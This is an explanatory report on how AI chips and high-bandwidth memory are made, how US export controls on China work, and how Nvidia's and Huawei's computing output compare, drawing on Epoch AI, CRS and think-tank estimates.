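# The American lead in AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking, and the export controls built on it

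## What goes into an AI chip, and what is an export control?

AI chips are processors built to train and run artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, while companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands do most of the manufacturing and supply much of the memory and many of the machines that the factories need. Export controls are legal limits on what may be sent abroad and to whom. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to restrict how much AI computing power Chinese companies can buy or build. *U.S. Export Controls and China*, a report by the US Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, describes two aims: to sustain the American lead in advanced chips and AI, and to slow China's development of competing capabilities, including in defence and intelligence.

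The export controls target specific points in a long production chain, so they are hard to follow without some idea of how a chip is made.

### The parts of an AI chip

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished device, which contains many dies. Nvidia's B300, a current chip from its Blackwell generation, is a finished device that joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

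The logic dies do the calculating, which for an AI model is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip Nvidia makes, suits this because it does many multiplications at once. Its speed depends on how many arithmetic units fit on the silicon, how fast they run, and how quickly the memory supplies them with numbers. HBM consists of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacked vertically right beside the logic die and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires.

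According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing hardware, a B300 can perform 13.5 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while its memory delivers 8 trillion bytes a second, or one byte for nearly every 1,700 operations. If a task uses each byte only a few times, the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data. This often happens when running a chatbot, because the chip must read the model's stored numbers again and again as it produces an answer. The mismatch has been growing. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double. Cheaper kinds of memory are slower, and Nvidia began moving its data-centre chips to HBM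 in 2016.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia's engineers in California lay out the B300's circuits using electronic design automation (EDA) software from suppliers such as Cadence, another American firm. Nvidia has no factory for logic dies, so it sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC in Taiwan is the foundry for Nvidia's leading chips. The design becomes a set of photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip.

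Lithography then prints those patterns. TSMC coats a disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical, and a machine projects the mask's pattern onto it, one small field at a time. The size of that field limits a single logic die to about 850 square millimetres. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), with a wavelength of 193 nanometres in the most capable models. The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), at 13.5 nanometres, and print much finer features in one pass. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and the leading maker of advanced DUV machines, which Nikon of Japan also makes. Advanced factories use EUV for the finest layers and DUV for the rest. A factory with only DUV can still get finer features by printing a layer in several passes (multipatterning), at higher cost and with more defects. Multipatterning matters for China, which has several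 hundred DUV machines according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank.

Lithography is one step in a cycle that repeats until the wafer holds complete circuits. Between exposures, other machines deposit thin films of material, etch parts of them away and inspect the result. Many of these machines come from American and Japanese companies, including Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. Each generation of this manufacturing technology is called a process node. Nodes have names in nanometres, and a smaller number means more densely packed transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The number no longer measures any part of the chip, so transistor density is a better way to compare nodes. Epoch AI gives about 224 million transistors per square millimetre for the TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's successor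 to Blackwell, and 113 million for the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading foundry.

Not every die on a wafer works. The share that does is the yield, and it falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw. In the simplest model, with defects scattered at random, the yield is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Suppose a process leaves 0.1 defects per square centimetre. A die of 8 square centimetres then comes out clean about 45 percent of the time, and one of 4 square centimetres about 67 percent. Double the defects and the figures drop to 20 and 45 percent. (Real factories do somewhat better than this, since designers include spare circuits and can switch off a faulty part.) A foundry with a less mature process therefore has a strong reason to keep dies small. Epoch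 AI thinks this is probably why the Chinese company Huawei gave its 2026 AI chip two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, after using two of about 665 in the model before.

SK Hynix of South Korea typically supplies the high-bandwidth memory for Nvidia's chips. The other large producers are Samsung, also South Korean, and Micron of the United States. These companies make DRAM dies on their own wafers, thin them, run vertical connections through the silicon and bond the dies into a stack, commonly eight or more high. Stacking has its own yield, because one bad die or joint can spoil the whole stack. China's main hope for a domestic supply is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest DRAM maker.

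Advanced packaging joins logic dies and memory stacks into a single package. For Nvidia, this mostly happens at TSMC in Taiwan. The dies and stacks sit side by side on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon that does no computing but carries dense copper wiring, because an ordinary circuit board could not hold enough connections. Packaging also lets designers get around the limit on die size by placing two logic dies next to each other and linking them closely enough to work as a single processor. A package that fails at this stage wastes good logic dies and costly memory.

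Finished chips go to companies that build servers, such as Foxconn of Taiwan and Supermicro of the United States. Nvidia's standard large system links 72 GPUs in one rack, and training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips. The racks are installed in data centres, often ones whose owners rent out computing power over the internet. A customer can therefore train a model on chips it does not own, in a country where it has no office.

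### How American export controls work

Most goods leave the United States without special permission. Controls apply to weapons and to dual-use items, which include AI chips. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) defines dual-use items as commodities, software or technologies with both civilian and military applications. For much of the Cold War and after it, Congress gave the President power over dual-use exports through laws that expired unless renewed. The last of these lapsed in 2001, and for the next 17 years the controls stayed in force under a declared national emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave them a permanent basis in law.

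The Act also applies outside the United States. The section of the U.S. Code titled *Authority of the President* covers the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of items under US jurisdiction, whether Americans or foreigners handle them. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay a $252 million penalty for sending chipmaking tools to SMIC without permission. It sent them through a subsidiary in South Korea, which made the shipments unlawful reexports. Under the foreign direct product rule, US jurisdiction can also extend to goods made abroad with American technology.

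The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. It keeps a list of sensitive items, the Commerce Control List, and sorts countries into groups. China is in Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo. Whether an exporter needs permission depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. For AI chips, BIS also considers where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by taking delivery through its office in Singapore. BIS can also add requirements less publicly, by notifying a particular company in an "is informed" letter that it now needs permission for certain sales. It reportedly sent such letters to three makers of EDA software in May 2025.

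The permission is a licence, which a company applies for from BIS by describing the goods, the buyer and the use. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can take part in the review. The law bars BIS from charging a fee for handling the application, and Congress has stated in the U.S. Code that decisions should generally come within 30 days. The policy under which BIS reviews the application matters most. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application on its circumstances. Under a presumption of denial, it starts from the position that it will refuse, but it made clear in 2023 that it can still approve individual cases, and the Congressional Research Service reports that it has done so. A licence requirement is therefore not a ban, and how much reaches China depends on both the rule and how officials use the discretion it gives them.

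Some controls apply to named organisations. BIS first published the Entity List in 1997 to keep goods away from programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The list now covers foreign companies, research institutes and individuals whose activities BIS considers contrary to American security or foreign policy. A committee chaired by Commerce, with members from State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on it. Each entry has its own licence requirement and review policy, most commonly a presumption of denial, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016). Some entries apply that presumption more narrowly. The entry for SMIC applied it to technology for nodes of 10 nanometres and below, but allowed case-by-case review of older technology.

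A listing covers an organisation's branches but does not automatically cover a legally separate subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed entities. It soon suspended the rule as part of trade negotiations with China, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, it therefore still matters which companies are named on the list, which includes Huawei and SMIC but not CXMT.

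### What the controls are aimed at

American policy towards China's AI hardware has three targets. The most direct is the finished chip. BIS sets thresholds based largely on computing speed and requires a licence to export any chip above them to China. The same controls make it hard for a Chinese designer to order an equally powerful chip from TSMC.

China could still make its own chips. A Chinese foundry may be able to produce a usable logic die, but without HBM beside it, the die makes a poor AI chip for many tasks. BIS therefore controls HBM separately from the chips that contain it.

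Chipmaking tools are the third target, and controls on them take the longest to have an effect. Lithography machines, etching and deposition equipment, and advanced packaging tools determine which logic and memory chips Chinese factories will be able to make in later years. Machines already in China can keep working for a long time, so these controls mainly limit expansion and improvement. They are also incomplete by design. The Congressional Research Service notes that China can still buy some chipmaking equipment and software, technology for older nodes, and some materials.

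The main rules, all issued by BIS, are these:

- October 2022: licence requirements for advanced AI chips and certain chipmaking tools going to China.
- October 2023: chips designed to fall just under the 2022 thresholds come under control, with revised rules on tools.
- December 2024: new China-wide controls on HBM and packaging tools, wider controls on other chipmaking tools, and 140 additions to the Entity List.
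- January 2026: case-by-case review replaces the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips.
- November 2026: BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds licence requirements for chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

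## How large is the lead in AI computing power?

A company's output of computing power is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the performance of each chip. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, trails Nvidia on both, so the gap in total computing power is larger than the gap in either one.

Analysts add up different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. The H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI divides a chip's 8-bit speed by that figure. Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, reaches about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as half an H100. The older Ascend 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit numbers, so it is compared on 16-bit speed instead. By that measure it counts as about three-quarters of an H100, more than the newer chip.

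In a study that it updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia would make 5.9 million AI chips during the year, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei would make 1.5 million, worth 880,000. The average Nvidia chip is therefore worth 3.9 H100s and the average Huawei chip 0.59. The gap works out as follows:

- Number of chips: 5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million = 3.9
- Computing power per chip: 3.9 ÷ 0.59 = 6.6
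- Total output: 3.9 × 6.6 = about 26

Huawei's output is thus a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's.

### Where the estimate comes from

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's total from the number of chips the company could equip with memory, its scarcest component. The estimate consists of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use slower, more plentiful memory, 320,000 Ascend 950DTs with HBM, and 430,000 of the older 910Cs. If each 950 counts as half an H100 and each 910C as three-quarters, the total is roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to the published figure. The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. For Nvidia, Epoch started from the company's share of the world's HBM, which it assumed to be 52 percent.

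The weakest part of the estimate is the amount of smuggled memory. Epoch AI inferred it from unusual revenue growth at two distributors of Samsung's chips, and calls the result highly speculative. About 230,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips depend on that memory. Without them, Huawei's output would fall from 3.8 to about 3.2 percent of Nvidia's. The assumptions most favourable to Huawei within the study's ranges would raise its output to only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

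Huawei's expected revenue fits the estimate less well. *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, an article on the technology site Tom's Hardware, cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. Across 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, while Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. Huawei may be selling the 950PR cheaply or keeping many chips for its own data centres. It may also be making fewer than 1.5 million chips, which would make the American lead larger than the study suggests.

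### How an earlier forecast has fared

In December 2025, Chris McGuire made a similar comparison in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The Trump administration had just announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, and McGuire wanted to know whether it was. The paper takes the speed of each chip from Nvidia's and Huawei's published roadmaps. For the number of chips Huawei would make, it uses a median case at the high end of public estimates and an aggressive case with twice as many.

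| | McGuire, median case | McGuire, aggressive case | Epoch AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia chips, 2026 | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | about 2% | about 4% | just under 4% |

Huawei has made more chips than McGuire thought likely, and Nvidia somewhat fewer. The ratio is at the edge of the forecast meant to be generous to Huawei, so McGuire's conclusion still holds. Huawei's good year in 2025 is also weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make, because many of the parts came from elsewhere. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and McGuire notes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024.

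McGuire also forecast that Nvidia's best chip, then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI gets a similar ratio, 17.5, by comparing Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950. But Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960, which is twice as fast as the 950, at the end of 2027. That would halve the gap until Nvidia releases its next chip. Reports suggest that Nvidia's densest Rubin Ultra racks have been delayed to 2028. Epoch AI expects a gap of 9 to 18 times in that year.

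McGuire's other scenario has China importing three million H200s in 2026, which looks much too high. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report of about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval.

### The gap depends on the measure

As recently as July 2025, the gap seemed to be narrowing. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that the best Western chips had been about ten times as fast as the best Chinese ones in 2018 but were by then only three times as fast. They compared Huawei's 910C with Nvidia's B200 at 16-bit arithmetic. Two things have changed since then. Huawei's new chip has smaller logic dies and depends much more heavily on SMIC. Developers have also moved towards shorter number formats, which Nvidia's chips handle especially well.

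A chip can work with numbers of 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip can process more of them each second, and many AI models lose little from the change. The 4-bit format is called FP4. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300 with the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's chip with faster memory:

| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 operations per second | 13.5 quadrillion | 2 quadrillion | 6.75 times |
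| Memory bandwidth (bytes per second) | 8 trillion | 4 trillion | 2 times |
| Approximate price | $40,000 | $20,000 (assumed) | |
| FP4 operations per second, per dollar | 0.34 trillion | 0.10 trillion | 3.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar (bytes per second) | 0.2 billion | 0.2 billion | none |

The most relevant row depends on the job. Training a model takes a great deal of arithmetic, and so does prefill, the stage at which a chatbot reads the user's request. Writing the answer depends more on memory bandwidth. Huawei designed its two versions of the 950 around this difference. The 950PR, with 1.6 trillion bytes a second of memory bandwidth, is for prefill, and the company saves its limited HBM for the 950DT.

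The lead is therefore somewhat smaller in memory bandwidth than in computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, all the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 have 26 times the combined computing power of all of Huawei's, but a little under 20 times the memory bandwidth. Half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs, which lack the 950DT's near-parity in bandwidth.

The prices are also less encouraging for Huawei than they look. There is no authoritative price for the 950DT, and a buyer has to pay for networking, electricity and engineers as well as chips. In 2022, according to Blablová and Rahman, Huawei's 910B cost about a third as much as an H100 and did about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic, so the two chips did about the same amount of arithmetic per dollar. Huawei has since fallen behind on that measure. More importantly, good value is of limited use when China's factories cannot make enough chips, and Chinese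 companies cannot make up the shortfall simply by spending more.

All these comparisons use maximum speeds from specification sheets. The newsletter ChinaTalk also uses H100-equivalents in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, but cautions against relying on peak speed alone. Tests by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek found that the 910C delivered about 60 percent of an H100's performance, compared with the 76 percent implied by its specifications. H100-equivalents may also understate how well the newest systems run AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

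### Joining thousands of weaker chips

Because its chips are weaker, Huawei connects more of them. Large models run across many chips, and chips sit idle while they wait for data from one another. Nvidia and Huawei therefore both sell systems in which a fixed group of chips shares an especially fast network. Nvidia's standard group is a rack of 72 GPUs. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks.

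On paper, the Huawei system is faster at 16-bit arithmetic, though it uses more than five times as many chips. According to the specifications in Blablová and Rahman, 384 of the 910Cs reach about 289 quadrillion operations a second, and 72 B300s reach about 180 quadrillion. The Nvidia rack is faster with shorter numbers, reaching 972 quadrillion at FP4, a 4-bit format that the 910C does not support.

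Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the last quarter of 2026 and can join up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. On paper, it matches the FP4 speed of about 17 Nvidia racks, or some 1,200 B300s, but its network works differently from the one inside an Nvidia rack.

In the rack, each GPU can send 900 billion bytes a second to the others, even when all 72 are sending at once. Such a network is called non-blocking. CloudMatrix has one too, at 400 billion bytes a second per chip. According to Epoch AI, Huawei cannot build a non-blocking network for thousands of chips, so the SuperPoD connects them in levels. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches connects eight pods. Neighbouring chips can exchange data quickly, but data for a distant chip has to pass through several shared links, any of which may be congested. Huawei advertises a rate equivalent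 to 1,000 billion bytes a second in each direction, slightly more than Nvidia's figure, but this is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and the data may arrive more slowly. Huawei has not published the figures needed to tell, such as how much data can pass each second between the two halves of a full system.

Nvidia's design also has a weakness. Data moves between racks at 100 billion bytes a second per chip, a ninth of the speed inside a rack. Nvidia relies on software to keep the heaviest traffic inside each rack, which is easier when 72 chips have so much computing power. Huawei's software has to do the same across a much larger and less uniform system.

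Some models suit the SuperPoD well. A mixture-of-experts model is made up of many specialised parts (the experts), and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. An operator can spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip stores and calculates less. The chips exchange many small messages, so the bandwidth of each link matters less. Google already connects 9,216 of its own AI chips, called TPUs, in a single system with a different layout, so systems of this scale are possible. Still, Epoch AI thinks there is too little evidence from real use to assume that good system design makes up for Huawei's weaker chips. A larger system also needs more switches and optical parts, which use power and sometimes fail, and Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-GPU rack.

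Huawei's chip output also limits how many of these systems it can build. Its entire 2026 output of 1.5 million chips would fill about 180 systems of this size. Even in the aggressive case, McGuire expected Huawei to build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 of its racks.

### CUDA and CANN

Real programs rarely reach a chip's maximum speed, and how close they get depends largely on software. Nvidia's CUDA is a collection of programming tools and ready-made routines that lets developers use its GPUs without controlling every detail of the hardware. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, appeared more than a decade after CUDA. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often describe it as unstable and poorly documented, and Huawei has sent teams of engineers to large customers to help them move their programs to CANN.

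Software can make a large difference to a chip's output. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (fragments of text) per GPU each second with one program for running models, and 9,228 with another. That nearly fivefold difference is almost as large as the gap between an average Nvidia chip and an average Huawei one. The test does not measure Huawei's own software, CANN.

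Direct evidence on CANN comes mainly from Chinese developers' experience. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers on hand, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia's chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek also generated most of its output for users on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to train models on Nvidia's chips and run them on Huawei's.

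Blablová and Rahman examined data on 130 language models from 2017 to 2024, more than 90 percent of which were trained on Western hardware. That share is hard to interpret because it reflects both software and supply. In 2024, Chinese customers legally received about a million Nvidia GPUs, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its 910B chips.

The position appears to be improving. The Ascend 950 has built-in support for CUDA's style of programming, and Huawei has released much of CANN for outside developers to inspect and change. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) on 50,000 Chinese chips. If so, Chinese hardware can already handle very large training runs. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, from the newsletter Tech Buzz China, questions whether Meituan's claim is technically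 plausible.

Huawei's CANN could catch up with Nvidia's CUDA, according to Epoch AI. CUDA improved because leading AI companies pushed Nvidia's chips to their limits and Nvidia fixed the problems they found. Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have a reason to push Huawei's chips just as hard, though for now they still choose Nvidia when they can.

### Installed computing power and spending

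The American lead is smaller when measured by the computing power each country already has than by what Nvidia and Huawei make in a year. Nvidia sells its chips all over the world, and China has bought or smuggled in many of them. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power that the world has acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself, which gives the United States roughly a sevenfold lead.

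The estimate relies on customs records, which are informative because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then ship them elsewhere. A Taiwanese news report on the data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), adds that the American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026 and that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number. China's chips must then be a little over half as powerful as the world average, a much smaller gap than the one between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's.

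In an older estimate, for May 2025, Epoch AI put the US share of the world's capacity in large GPU clusters at about three-quarters and China's at 15 percent. That estimate covers only clusters that researchers could identify, so comparing it with newer figures does not show that China's share has fallen by a third. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese part of such data as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

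Countries' shares of AI computing power can change quickly because most of the world's AI chips are new. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly AI survey, put the worldwide total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia alone should add more than that in 2026. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A country that kept buying at a constant rate would soon have a much smaller share.

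Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The 71 percent figure may be slightly too high, because the data leave out chips from Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors. The five companies also have data centres outside the United States.

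The size of individual sites also matters, because a developer can train a large model more easily with its chips in one place. Huawei has a data centre full of Ascend chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and its cost at $6.4 billion. That makes it about 7 percent as powerful as the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger should grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

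Spending points to a similar gap. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of over $160 billion each. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. McGuire found in late 2025 that the large American cloud companies together were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese counterparts, and cited a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio would reach nine by 2027.

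The spending figures are harder to interpret. McGuire argues that Chinese companies spend little mainly because they cannot buy the chips to fill more data centres. If that is right, the spending gap is largely a result of the chip gap and would narrow if more chips became available. Brookings mentions limited capital as well as export controls, particularly for start-ups, and the shortage of capital would persist even if Washington lifted the controls.

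### What Huawei leaves out

Besides Huawei, Chinese designers of AI chips include Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu, Biren and Moore Threads. Liang and Li count more than a dozen domestic brands in *China's AI chip swarm hits mass scale*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the computing power China produces. Including the other companies would therefore raise the estimate of China's 2026 output from 880,000 to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

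Nvidia is also only part of the American supply. Google designs its TPUs with the American company Broadcom, which Epoch AI estimates shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That was twice the previous quarter's total and more than twice Huawei's output for the year. Adding those two quarters to Nvidia's total gives 26 million H100-equivalents against China's 1.1 million, a ratio of about 24. Including chips from AMD and Amazon would raise it further. The comparison of Nvidia with Huawei is therefore a fair guide to what the two countries' companies can supply.

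China's own chip production is a poor guide to the computing power its developers can use, because they also have Nvidia chips. They imported some legally, before the controls and under them, and smugglers brought in others. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips had given China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total AI computing power and three-quarters of what Huawei is making in 2026.

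Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. National totals usually count chips by location, so a cluster in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if a company in Beijing uses all of it. China's 10 percent share of the world's AI computing power excludes such clusters, so it understates how much Chinese developers can use.

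## How much of the lead is American, and how much belongs to allies?

Nvidia designs most of the chips behind the American lead, but foreign companies do most of the manufacturing. American companies design nearly all AI chips and supply a large share of the design software and manufacturing tools. They do little of the fabrication, memory production or packaging.

| Layer | American companies | Companies in Taiwan and allied countries |
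|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and others: about 96% of new computing power | Very little |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence: around 60% | Siemens EDA, German-owned but based in Oregon |
| Logic dies for AI chips | Very little | TSMC: nearly all |
| HBM | Micron: 18% | SK Hynix: 50%; Samsung: 33% |
| Packaging of AI chips | Very little | TSMC and others in Taiwan: nearly all |
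| EUV lithography | None | ASML: all |
| Deposition, etching and inspection tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Tokyo Electron and others |

The 96 percent figure compares Nvidia and Google with Chinese chip designers, using Epoch AI's estimates for 2026. The figure for design software is from 2024. Taiwan is an ally only in a loose sense, because the United States has had no defence treaty with it since 1980.

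The American share of the lead is larger when measured by profit than by manufacturing. A B300 sells for about $40,000, and in recent years Nvidia has kept roughly 70 to 75 percent of its revenue as gross profit, so most of the money goes to an American company. The remaining $10,000 to $12,000 pays for manufacturing, mostly in Asia. Memory alone makes up half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a guest commentary on American export policy. The manufacturers are harder to replace than Nvidia. AMD or Google could take over some of Nvidia's customers, but no other company could do TSMC's work at close to the same scale.

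Chipmaking tools are hard to assign to a single country. ASML assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands, with mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and light sources from its own subsidiary in San Diego. A factory needs both these machines and American etching and inspection tools to make advanced chips. Several countries can therefore each disrupt production, but none could carry it out alone.

### Does the United States lead in HBM?

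According to an AI Frontiers commentary, three companies make 97 percent of the world's HBM wafers, and two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. These figures do not support the commentary's introductory claim that the United States leads in HBM production.

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts Micron's share of HBM revenue at 18 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, had about 83 percent (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding). A year earlier Micron was second, with 21 percent to Samsung's 15, but Samsung has since more than doubled its share. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) describes much the same order, with SK Hynix ahead, Samsung growing fast and Micron steady. Revenue is an imperfect guide to output, because newer generations of memory cost more. Still, for Micron to be making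 as much HBM as SK Hynix, its price would have to be around a third of SK Hynix's.

Micron has so far made its HBM in Taiwan and Japan, so even the American share does not come from American factories.

The United States leads in buying HBM, and Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia alone takes about half. The American company AMD also helped invent the technology, working with SK Hynix before the Korean company produced the first HBM chip in 2013. But South Korea leads in making HBM, with the United States a distant second and China far behind both.

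### What America makes at home

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is the most important for AI chips. TSMC announced the project in 2020, and its first factory there now makes 4-nanometre chips. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that this factory was increasing production and contributing to the company's profits. The second factory was due to receive its machines in the last quarter of 2026, and the third in September 2027. TSMC was also preparing the site for a fourth.

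TSMC began work on a fifth Arizona factory on 4 December 2026. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), that factory has no public production date, and TSMC aims to start volume production of 3-nanometre chips at its second Arizona factory in the second half of 2027. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4-nanometre-class process, and in October 2025 the company showed the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona. Rubin, the generation now replacing Blackwell, uses a 3-nanometre process, so for now its logic dies have to come from Taiwan.

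TSMC's Arizona site is supplying Apple alone with 100 million chips in a year (AppleInsider, *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year*, 2026). A phone processor measures roughly 100 square millimetres, while an AI logic die can approach 850. At those sizes, and ignoring defects, Apple's chips use as much silicon as about 12 million of the largest AI dies. Nvidia needs about that many for the 5.9 million chips it is making in 2026, at two dies each. Arizona could therefore supply a large part of Nvidia's needs if the manufacturing processes matched and Apple gave up its capacity there.

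Packaging is a bigger obstacle. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) describes plans for advanced packaging on the site, alongside 2-nanometre chips and a newer process called A14. Until TSMC can package chips there, an AI die made in Phoenix will usually be shipped across the Pacific to be packaged into a working chip.

Three other companies are building up production in the United States:

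- Intel began making chips in Arizona in late 2025 on a process called 18A, which it considers a rival to TSMC's 2-nanometre technology. The first products were Intel's own PC processors.
- Samsung has a new factory in Taylor, Texas, and won a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 to make AI chips there for Tesla.
- Micron announced in June 2025 that it would bring HBM packaging to the United States. The first of its new DRAM factories in Idaho was due to start producing in 2027.

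SK Hynix also plans to package HBM in Indiana from 2028. Until these projects are running, the United States has no large domestic source of HBM.

### What subsidies and tariffs have changed

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, as well as a tax credit for chip factories. TSMC's grant of up to $6.6 billion is at most 2.5 percent of the cost of its Arizona project, which GeekRadar puts at $265 billion. The tax credit is worth far more. Congress set it at 25 percent of qualifying investment and raised it to 35 percent in 2025, for projects that begin construction before the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth factory four weeks before that deadline. In August 2025, the Trump administration converted Intel's grants into a government stake of about 10 percent in the company.

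The effect of tariffs is harder to isolate. TSMC raised its planned American investment to $165 billion in March 2025, while President Trump was threatening to tax imported chips. It promised a further $100 billion in July 2026, including at least four more 2-nanometre factories, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026). That brought the total to $265 billion. *TSMC Breaks Ground on Arizona Expansion* (Levytam, 2026) reported that TSMC's chief executive announced "another $100 billion" at the December ceremony. This may be the July promise repeated, since GeekRadar still gave the total as $265 billion the next day.

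Customers, subsidies and the threat of tariffs all pushed TSMC in the same direction, so crediting any one of them would be a guess. When the US government first put a special tariff on some advanced AI chips in January 2026, it exempted chips for American data centres, Nvidia's most important market.

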